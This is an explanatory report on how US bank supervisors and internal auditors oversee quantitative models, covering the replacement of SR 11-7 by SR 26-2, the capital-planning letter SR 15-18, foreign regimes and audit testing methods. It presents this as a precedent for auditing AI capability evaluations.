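# Internal audit of bank model risk management as a precedent for auditing AI evaluations

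## What do banks mean by model risk, and who checks their models?

Model risk management is the set of policies, people and checks a bank uses to control its quantitative models, from development to retirement. Banks use these models to decide whom to lend to, value securities, and set how much money to hold against future losses. A wrong estimate can cost a bank a lot of money before anyone notices, so large banks check their models in layers. The people who build a model test it, and then specialists who had no part in building it look for faults. Internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board, judges whether the whole arrangement works.

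Most of the vocabulary comes from US bank supervisors. For fifteen years the central text was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), written with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text sets no enforceable standards. The 2011 text is no longer current, but it describes the practice in much more detail.

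### A model and its three parts

The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* contains the full text of the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC later adopted as a third agency. It defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. One component of a model brings in data and assumptions, a second turns them into estimates, and a third translates the estimates into something a manager can use.

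A hypothetical bank has 10,000 personal loans of $10,000 each. The inputs to its loan-loss model are each borrower's income, debts and payment record, plus an assumption that unemployment will stay near 4 percent. The calculation is a formula that the developers fitted to past borrowers' histories. It estimates each current borrower's probability of default, meaning failure to repay, within one year. The estimate is 1 percent for the 8,000 borrowers with a clean record and 6 percent for the 2,000 who have recently missed a payment, so the bank should expect 80 defaults in the first group and 120 in the second. If it loses $6,000 after recoveries on each of these 200 loans, the expected loss is $1.2 million. The reported output is a page showing this figure to the finance committee, which sets aside that amount.

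The definition of a model has narrowed. Under the 2011 guidance, a method counted as a model even if its inputs were entirely expert judgement, as long as it produced a number. The FDIC also warned that user-built spreadsheets are especially prone to error. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies now define a model as a "complex" quantitative method, and they exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The formula for default probabilities is a model under both definitions, but a spreadsheet that only multiplies 200 by $6,000 probably no longer counts as one.

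### Two sources of model risk, and how they add up

Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The 2011 guidance treated error and misuse as separate sources of risk, a distinction that matters for all of auditors' later work.

A model can be wrong at any point from design to computer code, not only in its mathematics. If a software change makes the invented bank's system list 1,000 of the borrowers with missed payments as having clean records, expected defaults fall from 200 to 150 and the reserve falls from $1.2 million to $900,000, although the formula has not changed. The OCC warned in *Model Validation* (2000), a bulletin no longer in force, that bad data can make a model's output useless and that an otherwise sound validation will not necessarily reveal the problem.

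Misuse is harder to see, because every test of the model may come out well. The bank might deliberately extend the model to new products, for example by running applications from small restaurants through a formula fitted to salaried employees. It might also misuse the model inadvertently, by using it as before while markets or customer behaviour shift. The FDIC described both routes. A third kind of misuse is misreading the model's report. The OCC observed in 2000 that decision makers often mistake a risk estimate for the worst case, although plausible circumstances always exist in which the bank would lose more. The $1.2 million in the example is the loss expected on average, so a finance committee would be misusing a sound estimate if it treated that figure as the most the bank could lose.

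Risk also builds up across models. Suppose the same unemployment forecast feeds a bank's loan-loss, mortgage and capital-planning models, and each model has a one-in-ten chance in any year of badly underestimating losses. All three would fail together about one year in a thousand if the causes were unrelated, but one year in ten if the shared forecast were the only cause. The 2011 and 2026 texts both call for banks to consider this aggregate risk, which comes from common data, assumptions or methods and from models that feed one another. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2*, a trade commentary on the 2026 guidance, points out that loan-loss accounting, stress tests, liquidity and capital planning may all rely on the same economic scenarios and vendors. A reviewer who checks each model separately can approve all of them and miss the risk they share.

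### Who does what

The layers are usually called the three lines. The name comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's body, which published a revised version of the model in July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), an accountant's summary, describes the first line as the managers and operating staff who own the risk and run the controls day to day. The second line is the specialist risk functions that monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance without making management decisions.

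The 2011 guidance divides the roles into ownership, controls and compliance instead of numbered lines, and covers internal audit under its own heading. The two schemes roughly match: business units and model developers are in the first line, and independent validators are normally in the second.

Developers in the first line build the loan-loss model. They write down its purpose (estimating one-year losses on personal loans), choose the data, fit the formula and test it, including with extreme inputs such as 12 percent unemployment. The 2011 guidance called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and what its limits are.

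The model then goes to independent validation, which means testing by qualified people who did not build it and have no stake in its approval. The FDIC accepted that developers and users are sometimes best placed to do part of this work, provided that an independent party reviews it critically and adds its own tests. Suppose the validators find that the developers used only data from years of low unemployment. The formula may be right for ordinary times but uninformative about a recession.

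The model then needs approval, which often comes with conditions. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that found significant deficiencies in a model was to prohibit or tightly constrain its use until they were fixed, and to reject the model if they were too serious. Control staff were to have the authority to restrict use. In the example, they approve the model only for personal loans and ask for a more cautious reserve, within accounting rules. The guidance now in force is more flexible. The Federal Reserve says that validation generally comes before first use, but it accepts earlier use for an urgent business need if the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and sets suitable controls. The bank records the model in its model inventory, which lists each model's uses, owner, risk rating and validation status.

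Once the model is running, its users see its results every day and may notice faults that nobody else would. But according to the 2011 guidance, users are less likely to question a result that favours them. A lending manager, for example, will complain about a model that predicts too many defaults, because it blocks loans, but has little reason to complain about one that predicts too few.

Users therefore cannot be the only ones who monitor a model. Validators or other control staff also follow its performance and review material changes before the bank adopts them. In 2000 the OCC justified such reviews by warning that a modest change to an assumption can hide trading losses or a breach of a risk limit, and that senior management will seldom notice. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the 2026 text sets no fixed interval. Internal audit does none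 of this work itself but assesses how well the other two lines do it, without rebuilding the model.

### The three parts of validation

The 2011 guidance divided validation into an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis, and the agencies kept all three in 2026.

Evaluating conceptual soundness means asking whether the model's design makes sense and whether the evidence supports it. Validators of the loan-loss model would ask why missed payments should predict default, whether past borrowers resemble present ones, and what results another method would have given. They would also run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly and observing how the output changes. If a 1 percent change in income moves a borrower's default probability from 2 percent to 5 percent, the model is unstable. Validators can do all this before the bank uses the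 model to make any decisions.

Ongoing monitoring begins when the model enters use. It includes checking that data still arrive complete and that nobody has altered the code without permission. It also includes benchmarking, which compares the model's estimates with those from another source, such as a credit bureau. The FDIC cautioned that a benchmark is itself only another prediction, so disagreement does not show that the model is wrong, and agreement can give false comfort. Monitoring also covers overrides, the cases in which staff set the model's answer aside. If loan officers often override the model and their judgement proves better, the model probably needs rebuilding.

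Outcomes analysis compares estimates with what later happened. Its best-known form, back-testing, makes this comparison over a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose that after a year the invented bank counts 300 defaults against the 200 it expected. Even a perfect model would miss by some margin. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of (8,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) + (2,000 × 0.06 × 0.94), or about 14. The count should fall between roughly 173 and 227 in 95 years out of 100, and 300 is far outside that range.

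The validators cannot tell from the number alone what went wrong. The 2011 guidance listed three possibilities: a missing factor, another error in the model's specification, or chance. Suppose 120 of the defaults came from the clean-record group and 180 from the other. The default rates would then be 1.5 and 9 percent, both one and a half times the model's predictions of 1 and 6 percent. The model still ranks borrowers correctly, so the bank can still use it to tell safer applicants from riskier ones, but the predicted rates are too low and the reserve is $600,000 short. The equal proportional rise in both groups points towards something that affected everyone, such as unemployment. It also undermines the assumption that borrowers default independently, because people who lose their jobs in the same recession default together. The expected range around 200 should therefore have been wider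 than 173 to 227 from the start.

Outcomes analysis is the only part of validation that compares the model's output with actual outcomes, and it is slow. A one-year forecast takes a year to check. For models with longer forecast horizons, the FDIC recommended using early-warning measures in the meantime, but not as a substitute for back-testing. Where a bank lacked the data to back-test at all, the 2011 guidance called for closer attention to the model's limitations and full disclosure of them to senior management.

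### Effective challenge

A bank can carry out all these steps and change nothing. The 2011 guidance therefore made "effective challenge" its guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by independent people who are able to get a model changed. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on those people's incentives, competence and influence.

A validator who reports to the head of lending and earns a bonus on loan volume has poor incentives. Separate reporting lines help, but the FDIC regarded independence as a means to good incentives, to be judged by what validators actually do. Competence covers the business as well as the mathematics, since someone who has never seen how loan officers work may miss how they use the model's output. Influence depends on formal authority, rank and support from above, and it matters because even a brilliant report is not effective challenge if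 the lending division can ignore it.

Of the three, influence leaves the clearest evidence. The 2011 guidance suggested looking for cases where validation had led to a change in a model or its use. This indicator is useful but ambiguous, because a validation unit that never changes anything may be timid or may be reviewing good models. In the text now in force, the Federal Reserve asks for much the same qualities, which it calls expertise, independence and organisational standing. It adds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, regardless of organisational structure.

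### How the guidance developed

The OCC issued examination guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and an early bulletin on validating models in general in May 2000. The agency had seen several banks seriously harmed by relying on erroneous estimates or reading model results too broadly. The bulletin already contained the three-part model and early versions of the three validation elements, and it made internal audit responsible for verifying that no model entered production without the validators' formal approval. Banks had long used scoring models to approve individual loans, but the OCC (2006) noted in workshop material that they were increasingly using them to measure the risk of whole loan portfolios. It added that this use, together with the use of models to set regulatory capital, increased model risk. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve extended the guidance beyond validation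 to cover model development, use and governance, and the OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011) replaced the 2000 bulletin. The FDIC adopted the joint guidance in June 2017, according to the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the guidance's replacement.

### Why the comparison with AI arises

Developers of advanced AI systems also base consequential decisions on estimates. An AI evaluation is a test or study that estimates what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and the evaluations that matter most for safety concern dangerous capabilities and risks. The inputs include the test tasks and the elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out the system's full ability. Scoring turns the system's answers into an estimate, which the developer compares with a capability threshold, a level of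 ability at which its own safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Weak elicitation may make the estimate too low, and the developer may then release the system with too little protection, much as the invented bank held $1.2 million against losses of $1.8 million.

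## What do supervisors expect internal audit to do about models?

US supervisors now ask much less of internal audit in writing than they did before April 2026. The 2011 guidance, known by its Federal Reserve letter number, SR 11-7, had three paragraphs of specific duties for auditors, while its replacement, SR 26-2, has two sentences.

### The duties in the 2011 guidance

Internal audit's main task was to judge whether the bank's whole framework for managing model risk worked. In the FDIC version of the text, auditors were to consider whether the framework could deal with faulty models and misused ones, both individually and in aggregate. Their other duties supplied the evidence for that judgement.

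Auditors were to verify that acceptable policies existed and that model owners and control staff followed them. A bank can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If the invented bank's policy let lending managers use a new loan-loss model for two years before anyone validated it, staff could follow the policy perfectly and the policy would still be unacceptable. The policies were to cover everything from the definition of a model to the choice of vendors, and to state how much validation a model needed before it went into production. The board or its delegates were to review them every year.

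The model inventory had to be accurate and complete. Each entry was to list the model's uses, any restrictions, the sources of its inputs and its validation dates. An entry is inaccurate if it lists the loan-loss model as restricted to personal loans when the credit card department also uses it. Completeness is harder to check because a missing model has no entry. It also matters more, because nobody schedules a validation for a model that isn't in the inventory.

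Supervisors also expected auditors to use the records of model use and validation to check whether validations happened on time. Control staff could grant temporary exceptions, so a late validation was not necessarily a failure. The FDIC wanted other safeguards around those exceptions, such as a deadline for the validation and limits on the model's use in the meantime. Auditors therefore had to assess whether the bank's controls made up for any weakness in validation. For example, if the bank began using the loan-loss model three months before its validation was finished, it might have added 10 percent to the $1.2 million reserve until the validators reported.

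Auditors were also to check limits on how models were used. The validators in the example approved the model for personal loans only, so auditors would ask who set that limit and whether anyone would notice if a lending team used the model for loans to restaurants. Auditors were also to determine whether the bank had clearly documented its procedures for updating models, and then test whether staff followed them. These procedures are meant to catch events like the software change that reclassified 1,000 borrowers in the earlier example.

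Auditors were to check documentation and risk reports against the bank's standards, assess the computer systems that supported the models, and evaluate the reliability of the data. Assessing the systems and data came closest to examining the models themselves. Most of the auditors' other duties concerned the work of model owners, validators and control staff.

Auditors' most demanding duty came from the FDIC, which asked them to evaluate the objectivity, competence and organisational standing of the main people involved in validation, to find out whether those people had the right incentives to discover and report faults. Auditors were to give consultants the same scrutiny as the bank's own staff. No single record can show whether validators have the right incentives. A validation unit may have an impressive organisation chart and punctual reports while its head knows that blocking a profitable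 model would end her career at the bank.

Auditors were to report their findings to the board of directors or its properly appointed delegate. Senior management was also to review the findings and act promptly, but management runs the arrangement that auditors judge, so findings reported only to management might go no further. The FDIC also expected the audit function to have suitable incentives, skills and stature, much the same qualities that auditors were to look for in validators.

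### Two boundaries on the auditors' role

The 2011 guidance limited auditors to judging whether model risk management was comprehensive, rigorous and effective, and auditors do not rebuild models. If an audit department only validated each model a second time, nobody would judge the validation system as a whole.

Despite this boundary, auditors still needed to understand models. The 2011 text called for sufficient expertise in modelling concepts and in how particular business lines used them. Suppose a validator writes that the data for the loan-loss model are adequate, although they cover only years of low unemployment. An auditor without that expertise can confirm that the report exists and carries the right signatures, but one with it can also ask why the validator accepted data that include no recession. The guidance did not specify how much more than the signatures an auditor had to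 check.

The other boundary prevented auditors from reviewing their own work. Audit staff could carry out some validation activities, but those who did were not to help assess the overall framework. The rule applied to those individuals, not to the whole department, so a bank could lend a quantitative auditor to the validation team as long as someone else audited the result.

That arrangement is difficult for a small department. If the only two people who understand credit models both help with validation, the colleagues left to assess the framework may be independent but unable to understand the models. The bank could hire outside specialists to support internal audit. The FDIC attached conditions to such help, including a written scope of work and a designated person at the bank who can understand and evaluate the results.

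### What the Federal Reserve asks of the largest banks

The Federal Reserve (2015) set out further expectations in SR 15-18, a letter on capital planning. In capital planning, a bank projects its losses and income under bad economic conditions and decides how much capital (broadly, its shareholders' money) it needs to survive them. One plan may rely on dozens of models. Appendix E of the guidance attached to the letter describes internal audit's role and is more specific than the 2011 text about how auditors should reach and report a conclusion.

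The Federal Reserve expects auditors to perform substantive testing to assess whether the controls around the capital plan are effective. Substantive testing means examining the underlying records or results instead of relying on someone's description of a control. An independent outside firm may do some of the testing if internal audit oversees the quality of that work. The Federal Reserve also asks for "adequate quantitative expertise" but doesn't define "adequate".

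Once a year, internal audit reports to senior management and the board in time to inform their decisions on the capital plan. The report contains an opinion on the planning process, a statement on whether its controls are effective, and an account of progress on earlier problems and any open issues or uncertainties. The opinion goes further than the findings that the 2011 guidance required auditors to report, because it commits them to a judgment on whether the process as a whole is fit to rely on. A board that receives only findings has to work that out itself.

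Auditors must also disclose what they did not test. If they could not fully review a key process because they lacked time or the process changed too much, they are to document the gap and identify it as an area of potentially heightened risk. Suppose they tested 17 of 20 key processes and found nothing seriously wrong. Under Appendix E, their report has to name the other three. Otherwise, a director could easily take a true statement of "no material deficiencies" to cover all 20.

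Between annual reports, internal audit briefs senior management and the board, or a board committee, at least quarterly on the status of its main findings. It tracks management's responses and tells the board if management is not making the required changes, or is making them with "insufficient intensity". Auditors can therefore escalate a problem that management has formally accepted and then neglected.

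SR 15-18 appears to still be in force, but it applies to far fewer banks than it did at first. It originally covered the most closely supervised firms and others with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Since January 2021, the Federal Reserve has applied it only to US global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the financial system worldwide. A separate letter, SR 15-19, contains lower expectations for the next tier of banks.

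When the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, it listed only one other letter as superseded, on models for detecting money laundering. Its page for SR 15-18 carried no withdrawal notice in late July. The Federal Reserve (2026) then reported final changes to its stress-testing rules, effective 2 November, in a monthly summary that does not mention SR 15-18. This does not rule out a later withdrawal.

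Appendix E repeats much of the 2011 audit list, including checks on policies, the model inventory, documentation and data. If the letter does survive, those duties remain in current guidance for the capital planning of the very largest banks, even though the agencies removed them from the general text. The attached guidance also still tells banks to follow SR 11-7, which no longer applies.

### What changed in April 2026

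The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies kept the core of the auditor's role and dropped nearly all the detail.

| Subject | 2011 guidance (replaced) | 2026 guidance (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| When audit has a role | At banks generally | Where internal audit "is part of" the bank's model risk management |
| Standard for the overall judgement | Comprehensive, rigorous and effective | Rigorous and effective |
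| Repeating development or validation | Not audit's role | Generally not audit's role |
| Policies | Auditors check that they are acceptable and that staff comply | Auditors generally check that staff implement them |
| Model inventory | Auditors assess accuracy and completeness | No audit duty; a full inventory is "common industry practice" |
| Late validation, limits on use, model changes | Auditors examine each | No audit duty |
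| Data and supporting systems | Auditors evaluate both | No audit duty |
| Validators | Auditors judge their objectivity, competence and standing | No audit duty, though challengers still need expertise, independence and standing |
| Auditors who also validate | May not assess the framework | No specific rule, only a general warning about conflicts of interest |
| Reporting | To the board or its delegate | No recipient named |

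The opening condition can be read in two ways. The agencies may have been recognising only that small banks organise their checks differently, or they may have meant that a bank can choose whether its auditors look at model risk management at all. The difference matters least for the global banks under SR 15-18, since Appendix E assumes that auditors cover the capital-planning models. It matters more for a bank with, say, $60 billion in assets and many models outside capital planning.

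Dropping the word "comprehensive" may be only a drafting choice, but it fits the rest of the change. Auditors could find that a bank rigorously validates the 50 models on its list but has left 30 others off it. The 2011 wording covered that failure directly. Under the new wording, the auditors would have to argue that rigour includes completeness, or find a bank policy that requires it.

The 2026 text also states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, but a footnote says the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot criticize a bank merely for having an incomplete model inventory. If the missing models had led the bank to misstate its losses badly, the examiner could treat that as an unsafe practice.

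The legal change is smaller than it looks, because SR 11-7 was also supervisory guidance rather than a regulation, and in 2021 the agencies had already adopted rules confirming that guidance does not have the force of law. The tone has changed, though. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, referred to "supervisory expectations" and told banks what they "should" do on almost every page, while the new guidance mostly describes what sound practice "involves" or what banks "generally" do. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC set a threshold of $1 billion when it adopted SR 11-7. Both texts allow for exceptions when a smaller bank relies heavily on models.

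### Why the agencies changed course, and whether it weakens the check

The agencies attributed the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. They wanted a risk-based approach suited to each bank's size and complexity. In its news release, the OCC (2026) linked the change to its wider effort to reduce "unnecessary burden" and promote risk-based examination.

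The case against the old regime is that banks had come to treat the paperwork as an end in itself. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. It would have had little reason to say so unless some banks or examiners had been treating annual validation as compulsory.

Giving every model the same attention can leave too little time for the important ones. A hypothetical bank with 400 models and 20 validators, each working 45 weeks a year, has 900 weeks of validation time. Spread evenly, that is a little over two weeks per model. If 360 of the models are minor and need only half a week of monitoring each, the validators have 720 weeks left for the other 40, or 18 weeks each. The bank would produce thinner files on most of its models but learn far more about the ones that could hurt it.

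The 2011 guidance already allowed this kind of tailoring. It called materiality an important consideration and accepted simpler arrangements at banks that relied less on models. If model risk management had become a paper exercise, that was at least partly because of how banks and examiners applied the 2011 text. The agencies did not quantify the burden in the guidance or in the OCC's bulletin.

The new text arguably weakens the check by weakening the auditor's bargaining position. An auditor who found gaps in the inventory could once cite the supervisors' written expectation, and a reluctant manager knew that an examiner might raise the same point. Now the auditor relies mainly on the bank's own policy. If a bank writes an undemanding policy and follows it, its auditors would have little to report under the second half of the new test, although they could still say that the practice is not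 rigorous. At the same time, the OCC withdrew the model risk booklet from the handbook its examiners use, which removed some of the supporting detail.

Concern about weaker supervision extends beyond models. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the three agencies to reverse policy changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers. She argued that they would leave banks more exposed to cyber threats. Her complaint is about examiners, but internal auditors have more influence inside a bank when an examiner may follow up.

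The argument for tailoring is stronger for validation than for audit. A bank can safely spend less time on minor models only if they are minor, and under the 2026 text the bank decides which models are immaterial. Someone independent needs to check that decision, and also whether a model used for a $5 million portfolio is still rated as minor once the portfolio reaches $500 million. The older audit list gave auditors a clear way to check both, through the inventory and the limits on use. Banks can keep the old checks voluntarily, but the guidance is only months old, so there is no record yet of how many have done so.

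### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies say they left both out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning model that estimates default probabilities. A language model that summarises loan applications for a lending officer falls outside it. The Federal Reserve adds that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance, so the bank chooses those controls and any audit work.

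In American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentator objected that the agencies had not said who governs these systems. The commentator argued that every existing governance function, including internal audit, must revise its assumptions for machines that act without being asked.

In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request asks the public for evidence and changes no rules. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a report of 12 June, still described it as a plan, and there was no clear sign by late November that the agencies had published it. The FDIC has issued a separate request for comment on its examinations of banks' information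 technology.

CNA's unnamed sources said that supervisors were already relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, to oversee AI, even though the April text excludes the newest systems. By October the three agencies were asking banks whether they could track and audit AI agents' decisions, two people told Reuters, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

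The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence". The bulletin uses this term for AI in general, following a recent executive order. The framework's sixteen components include internal audit and independent challenge, which the OCC (2026) grouped with testing, documentation and vendor risk as sources of evidence that controls continue to work.

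The framework ranks risk differently from the April guidance, giving potential consequences more weight than technical sophistication. The April definition of a model leaves out simple rule-based software, but in November the OCC observed that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The OCC also recognised that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary or its behaviour changes with updates and prompts, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

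This framework is even less binding on banks than the guidance it supplements. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it establishes no supervisory expectations for them. Departing from it is not in itself grounds for a "matter requiring attention", an examiner's formal notice that a bank must correct a problem, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026). The framework also comes from only one of the three agencies, the OCC.

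### How other jurisdictions compare

Article 191 of the European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation applies to any bank that has permission to set its regulatory capital with its own credit-risk models. It legally requires internal audit, or a comparable independent unit, to review the bank's rating systems at least once a year, including the estimates of default and loss. The European Central Bank's guide to internal models explains how the ECB interprets the rules for the banks it supervises, but it is not binding in the same way. The Article 191 requirement is stronger than anything in the US guidance but much narrower, since it does not cover models that a bank uses only for pricing or planning.

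Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects internal audit to assess periodically whether model risk management is effective. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, is addressed to banks with permission to use internal models for regulatory capital, but it covers their other models as well. The statement sets expectations rather than rules. Japan's Financial Services Agency also chose principles over binding rules. In 2021 it published eight principles for systemically important banks, the last of which is about internal audit.

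Canada has moved in the opposite direction from the United States on AI. The definition of a model in guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, includes AI and machine-learning methods. The guideline takes effect in May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. The regulator will use it to supervise these institutions, although it is not legislation.

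## How does an audit of model risk management proceed?

An audit of model risk management starts with planning, followed by testing and a report to the board, and ends only when the auditors have confirmed that managers fixed the problems. The IIA's *Auditing Model Risk Management*, a practice guide from March 2018, covers the steps up to the report in detail. The guide is advisory. Because it is based largely on SR 11-7, its tests go well beyond what the general US guidance in force since April 2026 sets out for auditors.

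The hypothetical bank with 400 models is due for an audit. Forty of its models are high-risk and 360 are minor. The bank's policy calls for validating each high-risk model every year and each minor model every three years, so the validators should complete about 160 validations a year.

### Planning the audit

The auditors begin by collecting the bank's policies, model inventory, validation reports, management's assessment of model risk, stress-test results and the findings of earlier supervisory examinations. They also interview developers, validators and risk managers. Comparing these sources can reveal problems before any formal testing. For example, if the organisation chart shows four lending divisions but the inventory lists models from only three, the auditors know to look for missing models in the fourth.

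Next the auditors rate the risks. The IIA suggests a table with a row for each risk and columns for its impact and likelihood. The auditors first rate each risk as though the bank had no controls, then consider which controls reduce it, and finally choose the risks to test. Multiplying impact by likelihood to get a single score can mislead them. On scales of 1 to 5, an error in the loan-loss model might score 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, while blank fields in the inventory score 1 for impact and 5 for likelihood. Both products are 5, but the loan-loss error could cost the bank millions, while the blank fields might take up someone's afternoon. The IIA therefore advises giving impact priority in most cases. It also advises auditors to consider downstream effects, since an error in one data feed matters much more if 30 models depend on it.

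Auditors also need criteria, the standards by which they judge what they find. These can come from the bank's own policies, laws and regulations, or leading industry practice. Since the OCC and its partner agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, US auditors rely mainly on the bank's own policies. If a policy is too lax, they can still say that it falls short of good professional practice. Auditors should settle the criteria before testing, because a manager who has just failed a test has a reason to dispute the standard.

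The scope determines which parts of the framework the audit will cover. The IIA's list includes definitions, roles, the inventory, risk ratings, validation standards and the tracking of findings. Auditors examine how each control is designed and whether staff follow it. No single audit can cover every risk, so the bank might leave vendor models until next year.

The scope of the audit determines who should work on it. The IIA recommends assigning the most experienced auditors, who know both modelling and the business, to test validation. Less experienced staff can test areas such as governance and the inventory. The Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Supplemental Policy Statement*, which applies to institutions with more than $10 billion in assets, says that auditors recruited from elsewhere in the bank should wait a year before auditing activities they used to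 run. The April 2026 letter on models did not withdraw this statement. If the bank hires an outside specialist, the head of internal audit remains accountable for the conclusions. To check the specialist's work, the auditors might recalculate some results or ask another expert whether the conclusions are reasonable.

### Tests that can cover the whole inventory

Auditors can run some tests on all 400 models, because these tests mostly involve comparing lists, dates and scores.

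Auditors have to start outside the inventory to find models missing from it. If they pick 25 models from the list and confirm that all 25 exist, they learn nothing about unlisted models. The IIA suggests several sources of evidence, including signed certifications from business lines that their lists are complete, and any map that management keeps of which models feed which lines of the financial statements. Auditors can also sample the tools that the bank has classified as non-models. Suppose they trace 30 figures in the bank's accounts back to the calculations behind them and find 34 models, three of which are not in the inventory. The inventory fails the test, and the auditors would then ask whether the three omissions share a cause, such as a lending business that the bank recently bought.

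The narrower definition of a model complicates this test. A spreadsheet that counted as a model in 2025 may no longer belong in the inventory, so auditors need to know which definition the bank's policy uses. They would also want a list of everything the bank removed from the inventory after April 2026, with the reason for each.

*The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects of Its Model* (2022) gives a public example of an incomplete inventory. This report by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent office that audits the Federal Reserve, concerned models that supervisors use to spot weak banks and plan examinations. The committee overseeing these models kept two inventories. The one that was supposed to cover all the most important supervisory models omitted all the examination-planning models, and nobody had updated it since October 2020.

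Auditors also check whether the bank has rated models as less risky than they are. Because the rating determines how often validators examine a model, an owner who wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to keep it low. The IIA recommends that auditors apply management's own criteria to the models and compare the results with the ratings in the inventory. Auditors also ask for the facts behind each rating, such as the model's complexity and the importance of the decisions it supports, and for the approval of any override.

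Suppose the bank scores its models from 0 to 100 and treats those scoring 70 or more as high-risk. If 14 models score between 67 and 69 and only two score between 70 and 72, someone may be adjusting scores to stay under the line. The cluster doesn't prove this, so the auditors would examine the evidence for all 14 scores. A clear failure would be an owner scoring a model as simple when its technical documentation describes a complicated method.

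To find late validations, the auditors compare each model's last validation date in the inventory with the schedule in the policy. They also check some of the dates against the signed reports, because the inventory may be wrong. Suppose 22 models are overdue, and 15 of them have an approved exception that sets a deadline and limits the model's use in the meantime. The other seven have no exception and are failures. Some of the 15 may be failures too, for example if managers have renewed the same exception four times.

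The Federal Reserve had a more serious backlog in reviewing and validating its supervisory models. Its Office of Inspector General found that by July 2022 only two of 11 models in use had gone through both the oversight committee's review and independent validation, and seven had gone through neither. The records did not always show whether anyone had told the models' users about this.

### Tests that require opening the files

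Other tests require auditors to read the file on an individual model, which could take days, so they usually work from a sample. They check that validators independently tested each model's design and data, compared its estimates with outcomes, and did more work on riskier models. They also look for evidence that the validators had the skill, independence and authority to challenge the developer. A validation fails if the report only repeats the developer's test results. The IIA does not expect auditors to repeat the validation, although some of its tests involve recalculating selected results.

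The bank should run the same code that the validators tested. Auditors ask for both versions and compare them. One simple method is to compute a hash of each file, a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. If the hashes differ, the auditors look for an approved change and evidence that someone validated it. If they find neither, the test has failed. Assumptions often sit in a separate settings file, so they can differ even when the code matches. For example, the validated loan-loss model may assume 4 percent unemployment while the running version assumes 3 percent. The IIA therefore has auditors check separately that the running version contains the approved assumptions.

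Auditors also examine what happened to the validators' findings. Each finding needs an owner, a deadline and, once closed, evidence of the fix. Suppose the validators told the developers to add data from a recession to the loan-loss model, and someone has since marked the finding closed. The auditors would want to see the refitted model and the validators' new tests. If the file contains only an email promising to make the change, the finding was closed without a fix. Auditors also look for open findings whose deadlines managers have repeatedly extended. At the Federal Reserve in 2022, the oversight committee had no formal log and tracked findings through meeting minutes and an intranet site. The OIG's staff could work out the status of each finding only by searching through them.

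The IIA's guide also contains many smaller tests. The failures in this table are invented.

| Subject | Evidence the auditor wants | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | Minutes that show directors discussing model risk | Directors receive a report on models every year and never ask about it |
| Policies | The latest annual approval and prompt updates after major changes | The bank bought a credit-card business last year, but the policy doesn't mention card models |
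| Access | A list of the model's users, compared with the current staff list | A former employee can still change the model |
| Data | One set of inputs, traced back to its source | 600 loans in the source file never reached the model |
| Input warnings | A user's attempt to enter an obvious error while the auditor watches | The model accepts a borrower aged 400 |
| Vendor models | The vendor's monitoring results and a contingency plan | The vendor ends its support and the bank has no alternative |

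### What a clean sample can establish

A sample can miss a common problem. Suppose that 40 of a bank's 400 validations are defective and the auditors draw 25 files at random. Each file has a 90 percent chance of being sound, so the chance that all 25 are sound and the auditors find nothing wrong is about 7 percent (0.9^25).

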